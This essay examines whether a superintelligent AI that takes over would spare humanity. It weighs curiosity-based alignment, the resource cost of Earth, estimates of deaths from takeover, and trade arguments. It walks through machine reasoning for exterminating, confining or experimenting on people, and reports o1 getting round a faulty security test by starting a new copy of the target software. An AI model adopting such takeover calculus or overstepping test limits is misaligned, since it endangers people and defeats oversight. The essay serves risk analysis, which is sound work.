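Expansion could also be hard to see. Ord describes how a civilisation could hide by delaying conspicuous activity in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer warn anyone in the civilisation's path. Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly. A machine that wanted only to learn might not need to hide, since it would have little reason to rebuild galaxies or surround stars with solar panels. It could put a 30-gram probe on an asteroid in every star system and listen for the results. There could be one in our solar system, and we would probably not have noticed it.

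## Whether humans would be kept because they are interesting

A machine that only watched people from an asteroid would let them go on living as they do now. Bernal described a similar arrangement in 1929, except that his observers are people who have turned themselves into machines. He expected scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, to mechanise their bodies and become a new species. Everyone else, being prosperous and at peace, would not object until it was too late. If both species stayed on Earth, there might not be room for them, and the new one would then reduce the number of ordinary humans. If the new species moved into space, it could leave the Earth to ordinary humans as a zoo "so intelligently managed" that nobody in it knew they were there for "observation and experiment".

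Bernal thought this ought to satisfy everybody, since the scientists would get their knowledge and the humanists would get their good life on Earth. But his mechanised people also look back at the old planet with "a curious reverence", which gives them a reason to treat it well. A machine that was curious but not reverent might run the zoo differently or not keep one at all.

### Musk's argument

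Elon Musk's plan for AI safety relies mainly on making AI curious. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he said its purpose was to understand the universe. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (Shin, 2023) quotes him as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the Solar System combined.

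He preferred this to giving the machine a moral code, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. According to the transcript on Readwise, he also worried that a morality programmed into a machine would be easy to invert. People call this the Waluigi effect, after the evil double of the video-game character Luigi.

Musk gave a fuller version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. He said that to understand the universe you have to be curious and to exist, so a machine with this goal would want intelligence to last and spread. He said it would also want to know where humanity will go, which it could learn only if humanity continued.

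Patel objected that humans are trying to understand the universe too, but they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. Patel then asked whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms, since they may be more interesting than rocks but perhaps not more so than whatever a machine could turn them into.

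Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He expects robots to do most of the colonising of the galaxy, but thinks a few more copies of the same robot would add almost nothing. A machine that eliminated humanity would gain material for only a few extra robots and lose "the information associated with humanity", including the chance to see how people develop.

He called these outcomes "only probabilities" and doubted that humans could stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. He also said he would tell Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remember who made it and to expand human consciousness. That is a separate instruction to favour humans, and curiosity alone would not lead a machine to follow it.

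The argument from curiosity has five premises:

1. The machine values learning for its own sake.
2. Humans hold information that exists nowhere else.
3. Killing them would lose that information.
4. The machine could not learn more by using the same resources for something else.
5. The best way to learn from humans leaves them free and well.

All five have to be true for the argument to work. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all were true would be about 33%.

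### What the machine would count as learning

Machines might not become curious by themselves, so Musk proposes to train them to be. The writer Scott Alexander doubts that anyone knows how. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he imagines a company that rewards an AI whenever its behaviour looks curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala, sends probes to the moons of Neptune, and passes every test. But many goals would produce the same behaviour. For example, the AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because the children would complicate matters.

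Alternatively, the AI might want to know everything about the solar system. It could then achieve its goal by emptying the solar system, because there would be nothing left that it didn't know. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Musk's question of where humanity will go, remarking that "nowhere" is the easiest answer to arrange.

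Suppose a machine wants to know as large a share as possible of the facts about whatever exists. It knows all 50 facts about a barren moon and 10 of the 50 facts about an inhabited planet, or 60% of the total. Learning 20 more facts about the planet would raise its share to 80%, but destroying the planet would raise it to 100%, because only the moon would be left to know about.

Some kinds of curiosity avoid this problem. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent gets its score from what it learns, not from how little remains unknown, so it gains nothing by making the world simpler. But an engineer who trains a machine by rewarding curious behaviour can't easily tell which of these goals the machine has acquired.

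Musk's plan also relies on truthfulness. Patel questioned whether that would help, since physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union discovered true things about nature while working for terrible governments. His point was that being rigorous about physics doesn't make somebody safe to give power to. Musk replied that people who can't escape a system will do their physics within it, which may be a fair defence of the physicists but doesn't answer Patel's objection.

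Alexander thinks there is little evidence for the Waluigi effect. OpenAI trained ChatGPT very hard not to praise Hitler, and the training worked. If the effect were real, a machine trained to be curious could presumably also flip and prefer moon dust to cities. Alexander would rather build an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people, which wouldn't work on a machine whose own goal was curiosity.

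### Whether a copy would be enough

Suppose the training works and the machine wants to learn. Humans hold information that exists nowhere else, such as their memories and unwritten languages. But the machine might be able to extract that information and then do without the humans.

Alexander expects a maximally curious superintelligence to scan everyone, vaporise the original people because they are inconvenient, and use the scans to run many crude simulations and perhaps a few detailed ones. The crude ones might resemble the computer game SimCity, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic. Eray Özkural's *Godseed* (2014) similarly imagines an "infovore", a machine that consumes whole star systems, digitises them and stores them in an archive.

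Tom Dekan's essay *AI Needs Us?* defends the opposite view. He argues that a machine's model of humanity can never be the same as humanity, just as a map is never the same as the territory. Human life may be so complex that no description of it is shorter than the life itself. It may also be impossible to predict what a society will do except by letting it run. He compares people to snooker balls. According to a calculation by Berry that he cites, predicting the ninth collision requires allowing for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and predicting the 56th requires allowing for every elementary particle in the universe.

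The first two of these points are not enough to support Dekan's conclusion. A random string of a million bits has no shorter description, yet a computer can copy it perfectly in an instant. Likewise, even if the only way to find out what a society will do is to run it step by step, a machine could do that in a simulation, perhaps much faster than the real society runs.

The snooker-ball example gives a better reason to keep the original humans. Suppose that small errors in a simulation of humanity double every day. If the machine scans everyone to an accuracy of one part in a trillion, the simulation stops matching the real world after about 40 days. After that, it shows people who might have existed and a history that might have happened. To get another 40 days, the machine would have to scan everyone a trillion times more accurately.

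Whether that matters depends on what the machine wants to know. If it is interested in human nature, simulated histories may be better than the real one, because it can run thousands of them and compare the results. If it wants to know what the actual human race will do next, which is what Musk's question about where humanity will go amounts to, it has to let the human race do it. But the machine would also need a reason to care about humans in particular, because being unpredictable is not enough. A snooker table is unpredictable too, and few people would want to watch one forever. One commenter on Dekan's essay objects that the same argument would oblige a machine to go on calculating the digits of pi.

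Dekan also points out that a simulation needs an original to check it against. That is true at first, but another commenter replies that the machine can do without humans once it has calibrated its simulations. Even before then, it might need only a sample of humans.

His last argument comes from the novelist Iain M. Banks, whose books about a civilisation run by benevolent machines are also Musk's model of a good future. If a simulation is detailed enough to be accurate, the people in it may be conscious, in which case switching it off would kill them. This would trouble a machine that cared about people, but Alexander assumes that a merely curious one wouldn't mind whether they were conscious.

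### Keeping humans in case they are useful later

A cautious machine also has reason to spare the originals because it can't undo their destruction. In the early twentieth century, museums preserved many animals in formalin without knowing that it damages DNA. A machine that scanned humanity might likewise miss something it would later want to know.

Suppose the matter that humans use would be worth 8 units to the machine if put to another use, while its planned research on living people is worth only 1. There is also a 10% chance that it will later come across a question worth 100 that only living people can answer. Keeping humans is then worth 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11, which is more than 8, so the machine keeps them even though its planned research alone would not justify it.

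The calculation can easily go the other way. The machine would stop keeping people if the chance of needing them fell below 7%, which could happen as it learns more. If good scans could answer nine in ten of the questions that would otherwise need living people, the chance of needing them would fall from 10% to 1%, and keeping them would be worth only 2.

The machine also keeps its options open as long as it can bring humans back. A small breeding population would be enough for that, and frozen embryos might be too, if the machine could raise them. Its caution is therefore a fairly good reason to expect it not to let humanity disappear for good, but a poor reason to expect it to spare eight billion people.

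### Whether something else would be more interesting

Even if only living humans could supply a certain kind of knowledge, the machine might prefer another kind. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this problem by imagining that a company builds a superintelligence that loves symmetry. One could argue that it would protect humans, because the left and right sides of a human body match and humans manufacture many car wheels.

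The argument fails because a machine could rearrange the atoms in a person into something far more symmetrical, or turn a city into a factory for symmetrical objects. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the machine has such a peculiar idea of symmetry that it ranks humans above everything else. It still has no reason to keep the humans who are alive now. It would do better to clone the most symmetrical person it could find, or breed people who were more symmetrical still, and store them wherever they took up least space. They think the same reasoning applies to a machine that loves truth, but is harder to notice because "truth" sounds nicer than "symmetry".

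Musk's point about variety is a partial answer. For the machine to spare them, humans only have to teach it more than the least useful thing it would otherwise do with the same resources, even if other things in the universe are more interesting. If the alternative is building another identical robot, humans could easily teach it more.

Mowshowitz replies that if the machine cares about variety, it can make the robots different from one another. Suppose the machine learns 1 unit from the first individual of any kind, 1/2 from the second, 1/3 from the third, and so on. It then learns only a billionth of a unit from the billionth copy of a robot, so replacing a human with that copy would be foolish. But it learns a whole unit from the first robot of a new kind, so a machine that can keep inventing new kinds will want to use its resources to make them.

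The model has an unwelcome result for humans too, because they also come in large numbers:

| Number of people | Total the machine learns |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.5 units |
| 1 million | 14.4 units |
| 8 billion | 23.4 units |

In the model, the machine could keep one person in eight million and still learn about a third as much as it would from everyone. The real loss would probably be larger, because people differ from one another and a thousand of them can't form a society with cities and stock exchanges. But variety is always a better reason to keep a few examples of many things than to keep many examples of one.

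Humans have an advantage over anything the machine could design because they are the product of about four billion years of independent evolution and may have features it would never have thought of. Studying them could also help it predict other evolved species and the machines those species might have built. Somebody in the discussion of Dekan's essay argues that this advantage is small, because once a mind can create things on purpose to be interesting, whatever already existed is unlikely to be the most interesting. The advantage lasts only as long as the machine can learn something from humans' independent origin that it can't learn by running its own evolutionary experiments.

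### The problem of measuring interest

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed rewarding machines for progress in compression, has made the most technical case that a curious machine would value humans. According to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, he argued that a machine whose goal was to find simple explanations for its observations would appreciate both science and art, and would treat humans as natural allies because they produce both.

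Yudkowsky raised an objection in 2009, after Schmidhuber gave a talk on the subject. The machine could build a huge number of devices that each turn a short hidden number, or seed, into a long, complicated stream of data. When a device reveals its seed, the machine suddenly has a very simple explanation for everything the device produced. It could make such discoveries millions of times more often than it could by talking to people. A human would find these discoveries hollow, but the machine's goal doesn't exclude them.

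An agent that seeks information gain would not fall for this trick. If it already knows that the devices choose their seeds at random, it places no more value on learning a particular seed than on learning the result of a coin toss, which is none. For the same reason, it places no value on whatever is random in human behaviour. It values only the patterns it hasn't yet worked out, and it has fewer of those left to find each year it watches.

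Anybody who wants to protect humans by making a machine curious therefore has a difficult choice. If the machine values every unpredictable detail, it will always value humans, but it will value random noise more. Alexander imagines such a machine replacing people with noise because noise is more complex. If the machine ignores noise, it has less and less reason to watch people as it comes to understand them. The designers could solve the problem by giving the machine a special and lasting interest in people, but then that interest would be protecting humans rather than general curiosity.

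One could reply that humans keep producing new patterns. Nobody who studied the people of 1500 could have worked out the rules of jazz or the plot of *Hamlet*. Such inventions could hold a machine's attention for a long time, but only if the machine kept preferring them to the inventions of other machines.

Schmidhuber does not expect the fascination to last. In Scientific American's *Falling Walls*, he writes that life will hold the attention of some AIs, perhaps only until they understand it completely, but that most will find the opportunities of space more interesting. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he says they will then lose interest, as anyone does with things they understand, and turn to others of their own kind. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares humans to ants, which people find dull but have not exterminated. His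 argument for human survival has now shifted from the machines' interest in humans to their being too indifferent to bother killing them. Whether they would be that indifferent depends on what they would have to give up to spare the Earth.

### How a curious machine would treat people

Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit ...". A machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness. Or it might find them equally interesting and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. He adds that scientists have occasionally built colonies for rats to live in happily, but went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will swim before it drowns after seeing what happened in the colonies.

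Even Özkural, who thinks fears of AI destroying humanity are scientifically implausible, calls the goal of extracting information "rather ruthless". He says a machine devoted to wisdom might torture people to measure how much pain they could tolerate. Shin was reminded of Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, in which a supercomputer kills everyone on Earth except five people, whom it torments forever.

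A species can be numerous because it is useful and still live badly, as farm animals do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that chickens are still the most efficient way for people to get eggs, so factory farms keep them, but in terrible conditions. Breeders have produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk, and farmers decide which cattle may mate. Some people press farms to treat animals better, but only because they care about the animals as well as cheap eggs. Companies are already trying to make beef without cows, so cattle may not stay useful enough for people to keep.

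The best reply to all this is that interference spoils the data, because people kept in tanks don't behave as they otherwise would. A machine that wants to know how humans invent religions, fall in love or run an economy has to let them do it, and it will learn most if they don't know it is watching. Musk seems to have something like this in mind. In an interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026) reported in *Musk Makes a Startling Prediction*, he said that people don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest, and that a superintelligent AI might have just as little interest in controlling humans.

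This is a good argument against some experiments but not all. A machine doesn't spoil an experiment if the subjects can't tell they are in one. If it wanted to know how drought affects politics, it could cause a drought that farmers would assume was natural.

The machine also can't learn everything by watching a single world. If a civilisation collapses after a plague, an observer can't be sure the plague caused the collapse. With a hundred similar worlds, the machine could start a plague on fifty of them and compare them with the rest. One commenter on Dekan's essay imagines thousands of planets where real people live ordinary lives under a sky that is artificial beyond a certain distance. In that future, curiosity leads the machine to keep far more humans than are alive today, but also gives it a reason to make many of them miserable.

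A machine that never interfered with people would watch a famine or a nuclear war as attentively as a golden age, and would not help. People might be entirely free under such a machine, but they would do well only if they managed it by themselves. For the machine to give people both freedom and well-being, it would have to find thriving people more informative than any other kind, even after studying them for thousands of years, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

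### What each kind of curiosity would preserve

The different versions of the argument lead to different ways of keeping humans:

| What the machine wants to learn | What it has a reason to keep | When the reason ends |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about humanity's past | A stored record | When it no longer cares about its history |
| How people in general behave | A running digital copy, at first with some living people to check it | When it has found the patterns |
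| How human bodies and minds respond to experiments | A confined population | When other experiments would teach it more |
| What the real humanity will do if nobody interferes | A free population | When it can predict the answer, or something else interests it more |
| How different kinds of mind compare | A small population, probably confined | When it has learned what this kind can teach |

Only an interest in humanity's undisturbed future would lead a machine to keep people free, and a machine could be extremely curious without having this narrow interest. Life in Bernal's zoo would look much like freedom to the people inside, but they are confined, because the keepers manage their surroundings. Musk's protected zones for chimpanzees also confine them. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would want to expand human civilisation,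 partly because he planned to instruct it to do so.

Curiosity about the past is the easiest kind to satisfy without keeping anyone alive. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a machine might preserve human brains, or keep a file recording where all our atoms used to be. The most plausible way they know for humans to go on living after superintelligence is that the machine's probes meet aliens in deep space, who buy a copy of such a file and run the people in it for their own purposes. Even then, it would be debatable whether everyone had died.

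Some of Musk's own later remarks count against the idea that a superior mind would find us worth studying. In an interview for Tablet magazine's podcast in December 2026, he suggested that aliens may not have contacted us because they find us too primitive. *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans* (ifeng, 2026) reports that he compared them to people who sail past an island of chimpanzees, look once and move on. If advanced aliens would find us so uninteresting, a superintelligence might too, especially one that had developed on Earth and already read everything we had written. In the same interview, Musk gave a different reason to keep humans, as a backup in case digital minds turned out to be unreliable.

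Özkural ranks eleven possible goals for a machine from least to most dangerous, and gaining wisdom comes fourth. The safest is to preserve life and culture and spread them through the universe. He thinks curiosity would work better combined with a goal like this. Even then, a machine that valued all life might kill many humans if they threatened the rest of the biosphere.

He also considers a "prime directive" that would forbid a machine to interfere with the activities of any other intelligent agent. A curious machine that obeyed this rule could study humans, but it could not confine them, experiment on them or take their planet apart. It also could not stop them from destroying themselves.

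## What humans would cost a machine civilisation and what they could offer it

Machines with no special interest in people might still leave them alone if that meant giving up almost nothing, or keep them if people had something to offer in return. Optimists often rely on the first possibility, arguing that the Earth is such a tiny part of the Solar System that machines would not bother with it.

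### Earth's share of the sunlight

The Sun shines equally in every direction. By the time its light has travelled as far as the Earth, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πr², where r is its radius. Dividing the disc by the sphere gives the Earth's share of the light:

(r / 2d)² = (6,371 km ÷ (2 × 149.6 million km))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

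A machine trying to collect as much energy as possible might build a Dyson shell, a swarm of solar panels surrounding the Sun. If it left a gap so that sunlight could still reach the Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy.

People could survive on much less. Yudkowsky (2024) points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Crops waste most of the light they receive, but even if they stored only 1% of it, about 1/2,000 of the Earth's sunlight would be enough.

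### What the calculation leaves out

A gap in the shell would not be enough to keep the Earth habitable, because the panels would eventually give off, as heat, all the energy they absb from sunlight. One commenter on the forum version of Yudkowsky's essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, notes that the panels would send the Earth about as much infrared as it already receives in sunlight. A planet's temperature, measured from absolute zero, rises roughly with the fourth root of the energy it absorbs. Doubling that energy would therefore raise the temperature by about 19%, taking the Earth's average from 15°C to about 69°C. The machine would also have to put up a heat shield or direct the panels' waste heat away from the Earth.

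Industry on Earth would cause the same problem. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly 1/6,000 of the sunlight the planet absorbs. If machines doubled that every year, their waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 13 years. To keep people alive outdoors, the machines would have to stop expanding on Earth long before then and build elsewhere.

That might delay them, and delay could be a far greater loss than the sunlight. By Ord's figures, about three galaxies move out of reach every year. If the reachable galaxies contain 10^21 stars, a machine that is ready to launch its probes loses nearly 5,000 stars for every second it waits. Leaving the gap in the shell gives up less than a billionth of one star's output.

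Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, guesses that keeping people alive would delay a machine's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Exponential growth would lead us to expect a delay of this size. If machine industry doubles every six months, leaving half of the starting resources to humans would set a machine back six months rather than halving its eventual reach. The delay might be even shorter under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, which takes apart Mercury rather than the Earth. Even a full year's delay would lose the machine only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies.

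The Earth's matter would be more useful to a machine civilisation than its sunlight. The planet has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, and taking it apart would use about a week of the Sun's output. Living things could also be burned as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls, from a calculation he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to a square metre in a day. A complete Dyson shell would take less than a thousandth of a second to collect as much energy as the whole biosphere contains. Burning the biosphere would therefore help a machine only at the start, before it had built much in space.

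The remaining drawback of keeping humans is the danger they pose. Soares argues that a humanity that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch all of them forever. Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh everything else. Suppose leaving humans free gives them a one-in-a-million chance of building a rival that takes half of what the machine would otherwise own. The machine's expected loss is then one part in two million. Greenblatt thinks preserving the whole Earth would probably use less than one part in a billion of the machine's resources, so the expected loss from a rival would be at least 500 times as large.

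But the machine has options besides killing everyone, such as taking away the factories that make computer chips. Another commenter on Soares's post suggests that it could assign several superintelligent police to every person, since running them would not take much more energy than feeding the person. Humans also become less of a danger to the machine as it grows. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, imagine machines that control the Earth and leave people in a kind of wildlife refuge. Once humans can no longer threaten the machines, they say, the only drawback to keeping them is that the machines can't use the same resources for something else.

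The risk is therefore highest early on, when a machine is still weak enough to fear people. It also applies to a machine that only wants to be left alone. Cappelen and colleagues expect that if such a machine flew into space without harming anyone, AI companies would build another that they could exploit. Humans would then have to survive that machine too.

### Whether a machine would pay a tiny price

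Yudkowsky replies to the argument from size that nobody gives something up merely because it is a small part of what they have. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, had about $170 billion when the essay appeared. The Earth's share of the sunlight is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it. Even if he spent his money at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about two billion purchases, and there are far more possible purchases than that.

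A machine that wanted people to live could keep them alive on 800 gigawatts, even if the Solar System were small. Yudkowsky concludes that whether a machine would spare humans depends almost entirely on whether it wants to, and very little on how many resources it has.

The richer a machine is, though, the weaker its wish to keep humans can be and still be enough. Suppose a machine values human survival as much as a fraction *w* of everything it could ever own, and would have to give up a fraction *c* to spare humans. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *w* is zero, it won't spare them however small *c* is. But if *c* is one billionth, a machine whose *w* is one millionth would be willing to give up a thousand times as much as it needs to.

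The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put this point to Soares in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guessed that killing humans could increase a machine's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He argued that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would therefore matter more than the resources, so Soares should have discussed whether machines would have one. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most others don't believe in.

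Soares answered that his post was only about truly indifferent machines. He accepted that a machine might well care slightly about something resembling humans, but he doubted that this would save anyone. People trying to preserve nature might redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered, and a machine that liked humans might replace them with an improved imitation. He also thought that giving a machine even a little of the right kind of concern was almost as hard as giving it good goals in general.

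Christiano's best argument that machines would care slightly about humans is that minds tend to have messy preferences. Humans want many unrelated things, including for weaker creatures to get what they want. Suppose a machine has 100 separate desires, and each has a 1% chance of including some concern for the people who already exist. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one desire includes such concern is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

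Yudkowsky uses the same kind of reasoning to reach a less comforting conclusion. He argues that if training gives a machine a hundred uncontrolled desires, at least one will probably be impossible to satisfy fully, so the machine will always have a use for more energy. Both arguments can be right, because a machine could want nearly everything and still set aside a billionth for people. But it could also have a small desire that is bad for humans, such as to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre, and that would matter just as much.

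Some people reply to Yudkowsky that machines might be easily satisfied. His counterexample is OpenAI's o1, which had to break into some software in a security test. A fault in the test kept the software from starting, so o1 found another way into the system, started a new copy and got the answer from it. Yudkowsky thinks companies will keep building machines this persistent because persistence makes them useful. A commenter on the forum version mentions a program for the board game Hex that often takes a slow route to a certain victory, since nobody trained it to win quickly, so machines don't always pursue every possible gain. But a hundred easily satisfied machines would not protect the Earth from one that wanted all the sunlight unless they were able and willing to stop it.

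Machines that learn their values partly from people seem more likely than not to care slightly about humans, but slight concern isn't enough to keep people free. A machine that uses a billionth of its resources on humans could preserve the whole Earth or put everyone in an underground shelter, and it may choose the shelter because it needs less of them. Even this small share might disappear if competition among machines rewards those that cut every unnecessary use of resources.

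### How many people a takeover might kill

Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate what would happen to the people alive at the time if AIs whose goals go badly against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power. He estimates that, on average, about half of them would die, and that the chance of extinction is about 25%. By extinction he means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. He also counts some other fates as death, including having one's brain copied into a computer without consent or having one's personality rewritten.

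He considers three causes:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average |
| An active wish to kill people or alter them beyond recognition | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends mainly on the slight-concern argument. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at 85%, and the chance that a small motivation would not be enough at about 20%. The chance that the motivation exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, which leaves about a 30% chance that expansion kills a large share of people. He lowers this to 25% because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation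 is large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AIs care about, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all.

A small motivation to save people might fail because the AIs regard a month's delay as a serious loss. They might be in an industrial race with one another and unable to agree to slow down. Or they might intend to save people but never do it, as human organisations seldom act on their smallest priorities.

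A small motivation also does little to prevent deaths during the takeover. A fairly weak AI might have to kill many people to be sure of winning, while a much stronger one could take control without killing anybody. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die is a war between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster would gain machines as a whole almost nothing, but it could decide which of them wins.

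John Clark Levin, a writer on AI, finds Greenblatt's middle outcomes unlikely. He expects a takeover to kill either very few people or almost everyone. He argues that people would fight back if machines were boiling the oceans, and either they would win early or the machines would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low while they function, but deaths can rise very quickly once these collapse. He compares this to fatal airliner crashes. About half of them kill everyone on board, and only a few kill around half the people. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate so carefully what it would lose by sparing humans, because today's AIs often misbehave in irrational ways.

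Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's, because they also cover futures without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That figure follows if a takeover happens only in the first two cases and kills half of humanity on average in the second, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89.

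The comparison with airliners is questionable because people are scattered over a planet, not all caught in the same crash. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's population without wiping out the rest. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, because a machine that has killed billions of people has given the survivors good reason to fight it.

Both sets of numbers are personal guesses about the minds of machines that do not exist yet, with no past takeovers to base them on, and Greenblatt calls his own notes "pretty low-effort". The results also depend heavily on the estimated chance that the AIs would care even a little about people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted his general reasoning but put this chance at no more than 10–15%, because any training that made the AIs care about people in the right way would probably have prevented the takeover too. Using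 that figure instead of 85% lowers the chance that a small motivation exists and is enough from about 70% to about 10%.

The estimates also provide little information about the distant future. Greenblatt would count it as a success if a human population survived the takeover and the next 300 years, even if the machines wiped it out a thousand years later. But the most dangerous period would be over by then, and machines that had already made the sacrifices needed to spare people would have less to gain by getting rid of them.

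### Labour and trade

People would be safer if a machine wanted something from them, because they wouldn't have to rely on its concern. The economic law of comparative advantage gives a reason to think people might always have something to sell, since two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything.

Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either. Each country wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is relatively better at buns, so it makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs:

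| | Hours without trade | Hours with trade | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Sylvania | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Now suppose that Freedonia is a country of machines and Sylvania is a country of humans. Trade saves the machines one hour. If seizing Sylvania's land took them less than two hours and saved them three, they would do better to seize it. The law of comparative advantage compares trade only with no trade, so it doesn't show that trade is better for the machines than robbery.

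Progress makes the comparison worse for humans. If the machines become a million times faster at making both goods, they are still relatively better at buns and gain from trade, but trade saves them only a millionth of an hour (about four thousandths of a second). Meanwhile, they can do more and more with the land.

The law also assumes that workers stay alive. A human worker has to earn at least enough to live on, and a machine will not pay more for a job than it would spend doing the job itself. Suppose a person needs 100 watts of food and a machine can do the same work on 10 watts. The machine will pay at most the price of 10 watts, which buys a tenth of the food the person needs. Even the job that suits this person best under comparative advantage would not cover their upkeep. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived, but whose work no longer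 covered the price of their hay.

*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives evidence that human help may already make results worse in some fields. A person and a chess program together now play worse than the program alone, and doctors who combine their own judgement with an AI's diagnosis often do worse than the AI. Instead of relying on people for unusual points of view, a superintelligence could design minds that are far more varied than ours and use less energy. Soares adds that a capable enough machine could turn a person's atoms into a better trading partner.

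People can also live on what they own, as a retired landlord does, without competing for jobs. Another commenter on the forum version of Yudkowsky's essay argues that AIs will grow up inside a system of laws and property, will be able to make contracts with us, and could get rich without overthrowing that system. War usually costs more than trade, and some countries with almost no army live safely beside much stronger neighbours. In this future, people could own shares in machine companies and live very well.

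Other commenters reply that the machines would eventually produce everything, while people produced nothing and still collected an income. The machines would need only agree among themselves to stop paying, which may not be hard for superintelligences. Property rights last only as long as somebody enforces them, and the enforcers would probably be machines too. One commenter observes that humans took land from frogs when they wanted it for farming.

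Owning property is still a better hope for humans than working. Machines might want secure property for their own sake, since even a powerful machine could worry that a stronger one would take what it has. If they all relied on a rule against robbing the weak, an exception for humans could worry every weaker machine. But the rule could just as easily cover only machines, as human property law mostly excludes frogs. People would be safest if the machines couldn't exclude them without weakening the rule for everyone else.

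### Whether machines need living things to keep cool

The scientist James Lovelock thought that intelligent machines would need us to help regulate the Earth's climate. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats living things and the Earth as a single system that keeps itself fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), which he adapted for the magazine Nautilus as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he predicts that these machines, which he calls cyborgs although they have no living parts, will soon think thousands of times faster than people. He does not expect them to go to war with us, because both sides need the Earth to stay cool and only living things can keep it cool.

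Lovelock offers several pieces of evidence that life cools the planet. The NZ Herald recounts his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water. *Gaia's Fever*, another extract from the book, describes how tiny sea creatures have locked carbon dioxide away in their shells, which now form chalk cliffs and limestone beds. If all that carbon had stayed in the air, he says, the Earth would be as hot and dead as Venus.

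Heat would endanger machines too. Lovelock sets the limit at an average temperature of 47°C. Above that, he believes, extra water vapour would trap more heat, and the oceans would eventually turn to a dense steam that dissolves rock, leaving the planet uninhabitable even for silicon-based intelligence. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could start this process by disabling the living things that remove carbon dioxide.

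Even if Lovelock is right about the climate, his argument gives machines a stronger reason to keep plankton and forests than to keep people. Humans do very little to cool the planet and have been warming it by burning fossil fuels. A machine that wanted a cool planet might decide that the forests would grow better without humans.

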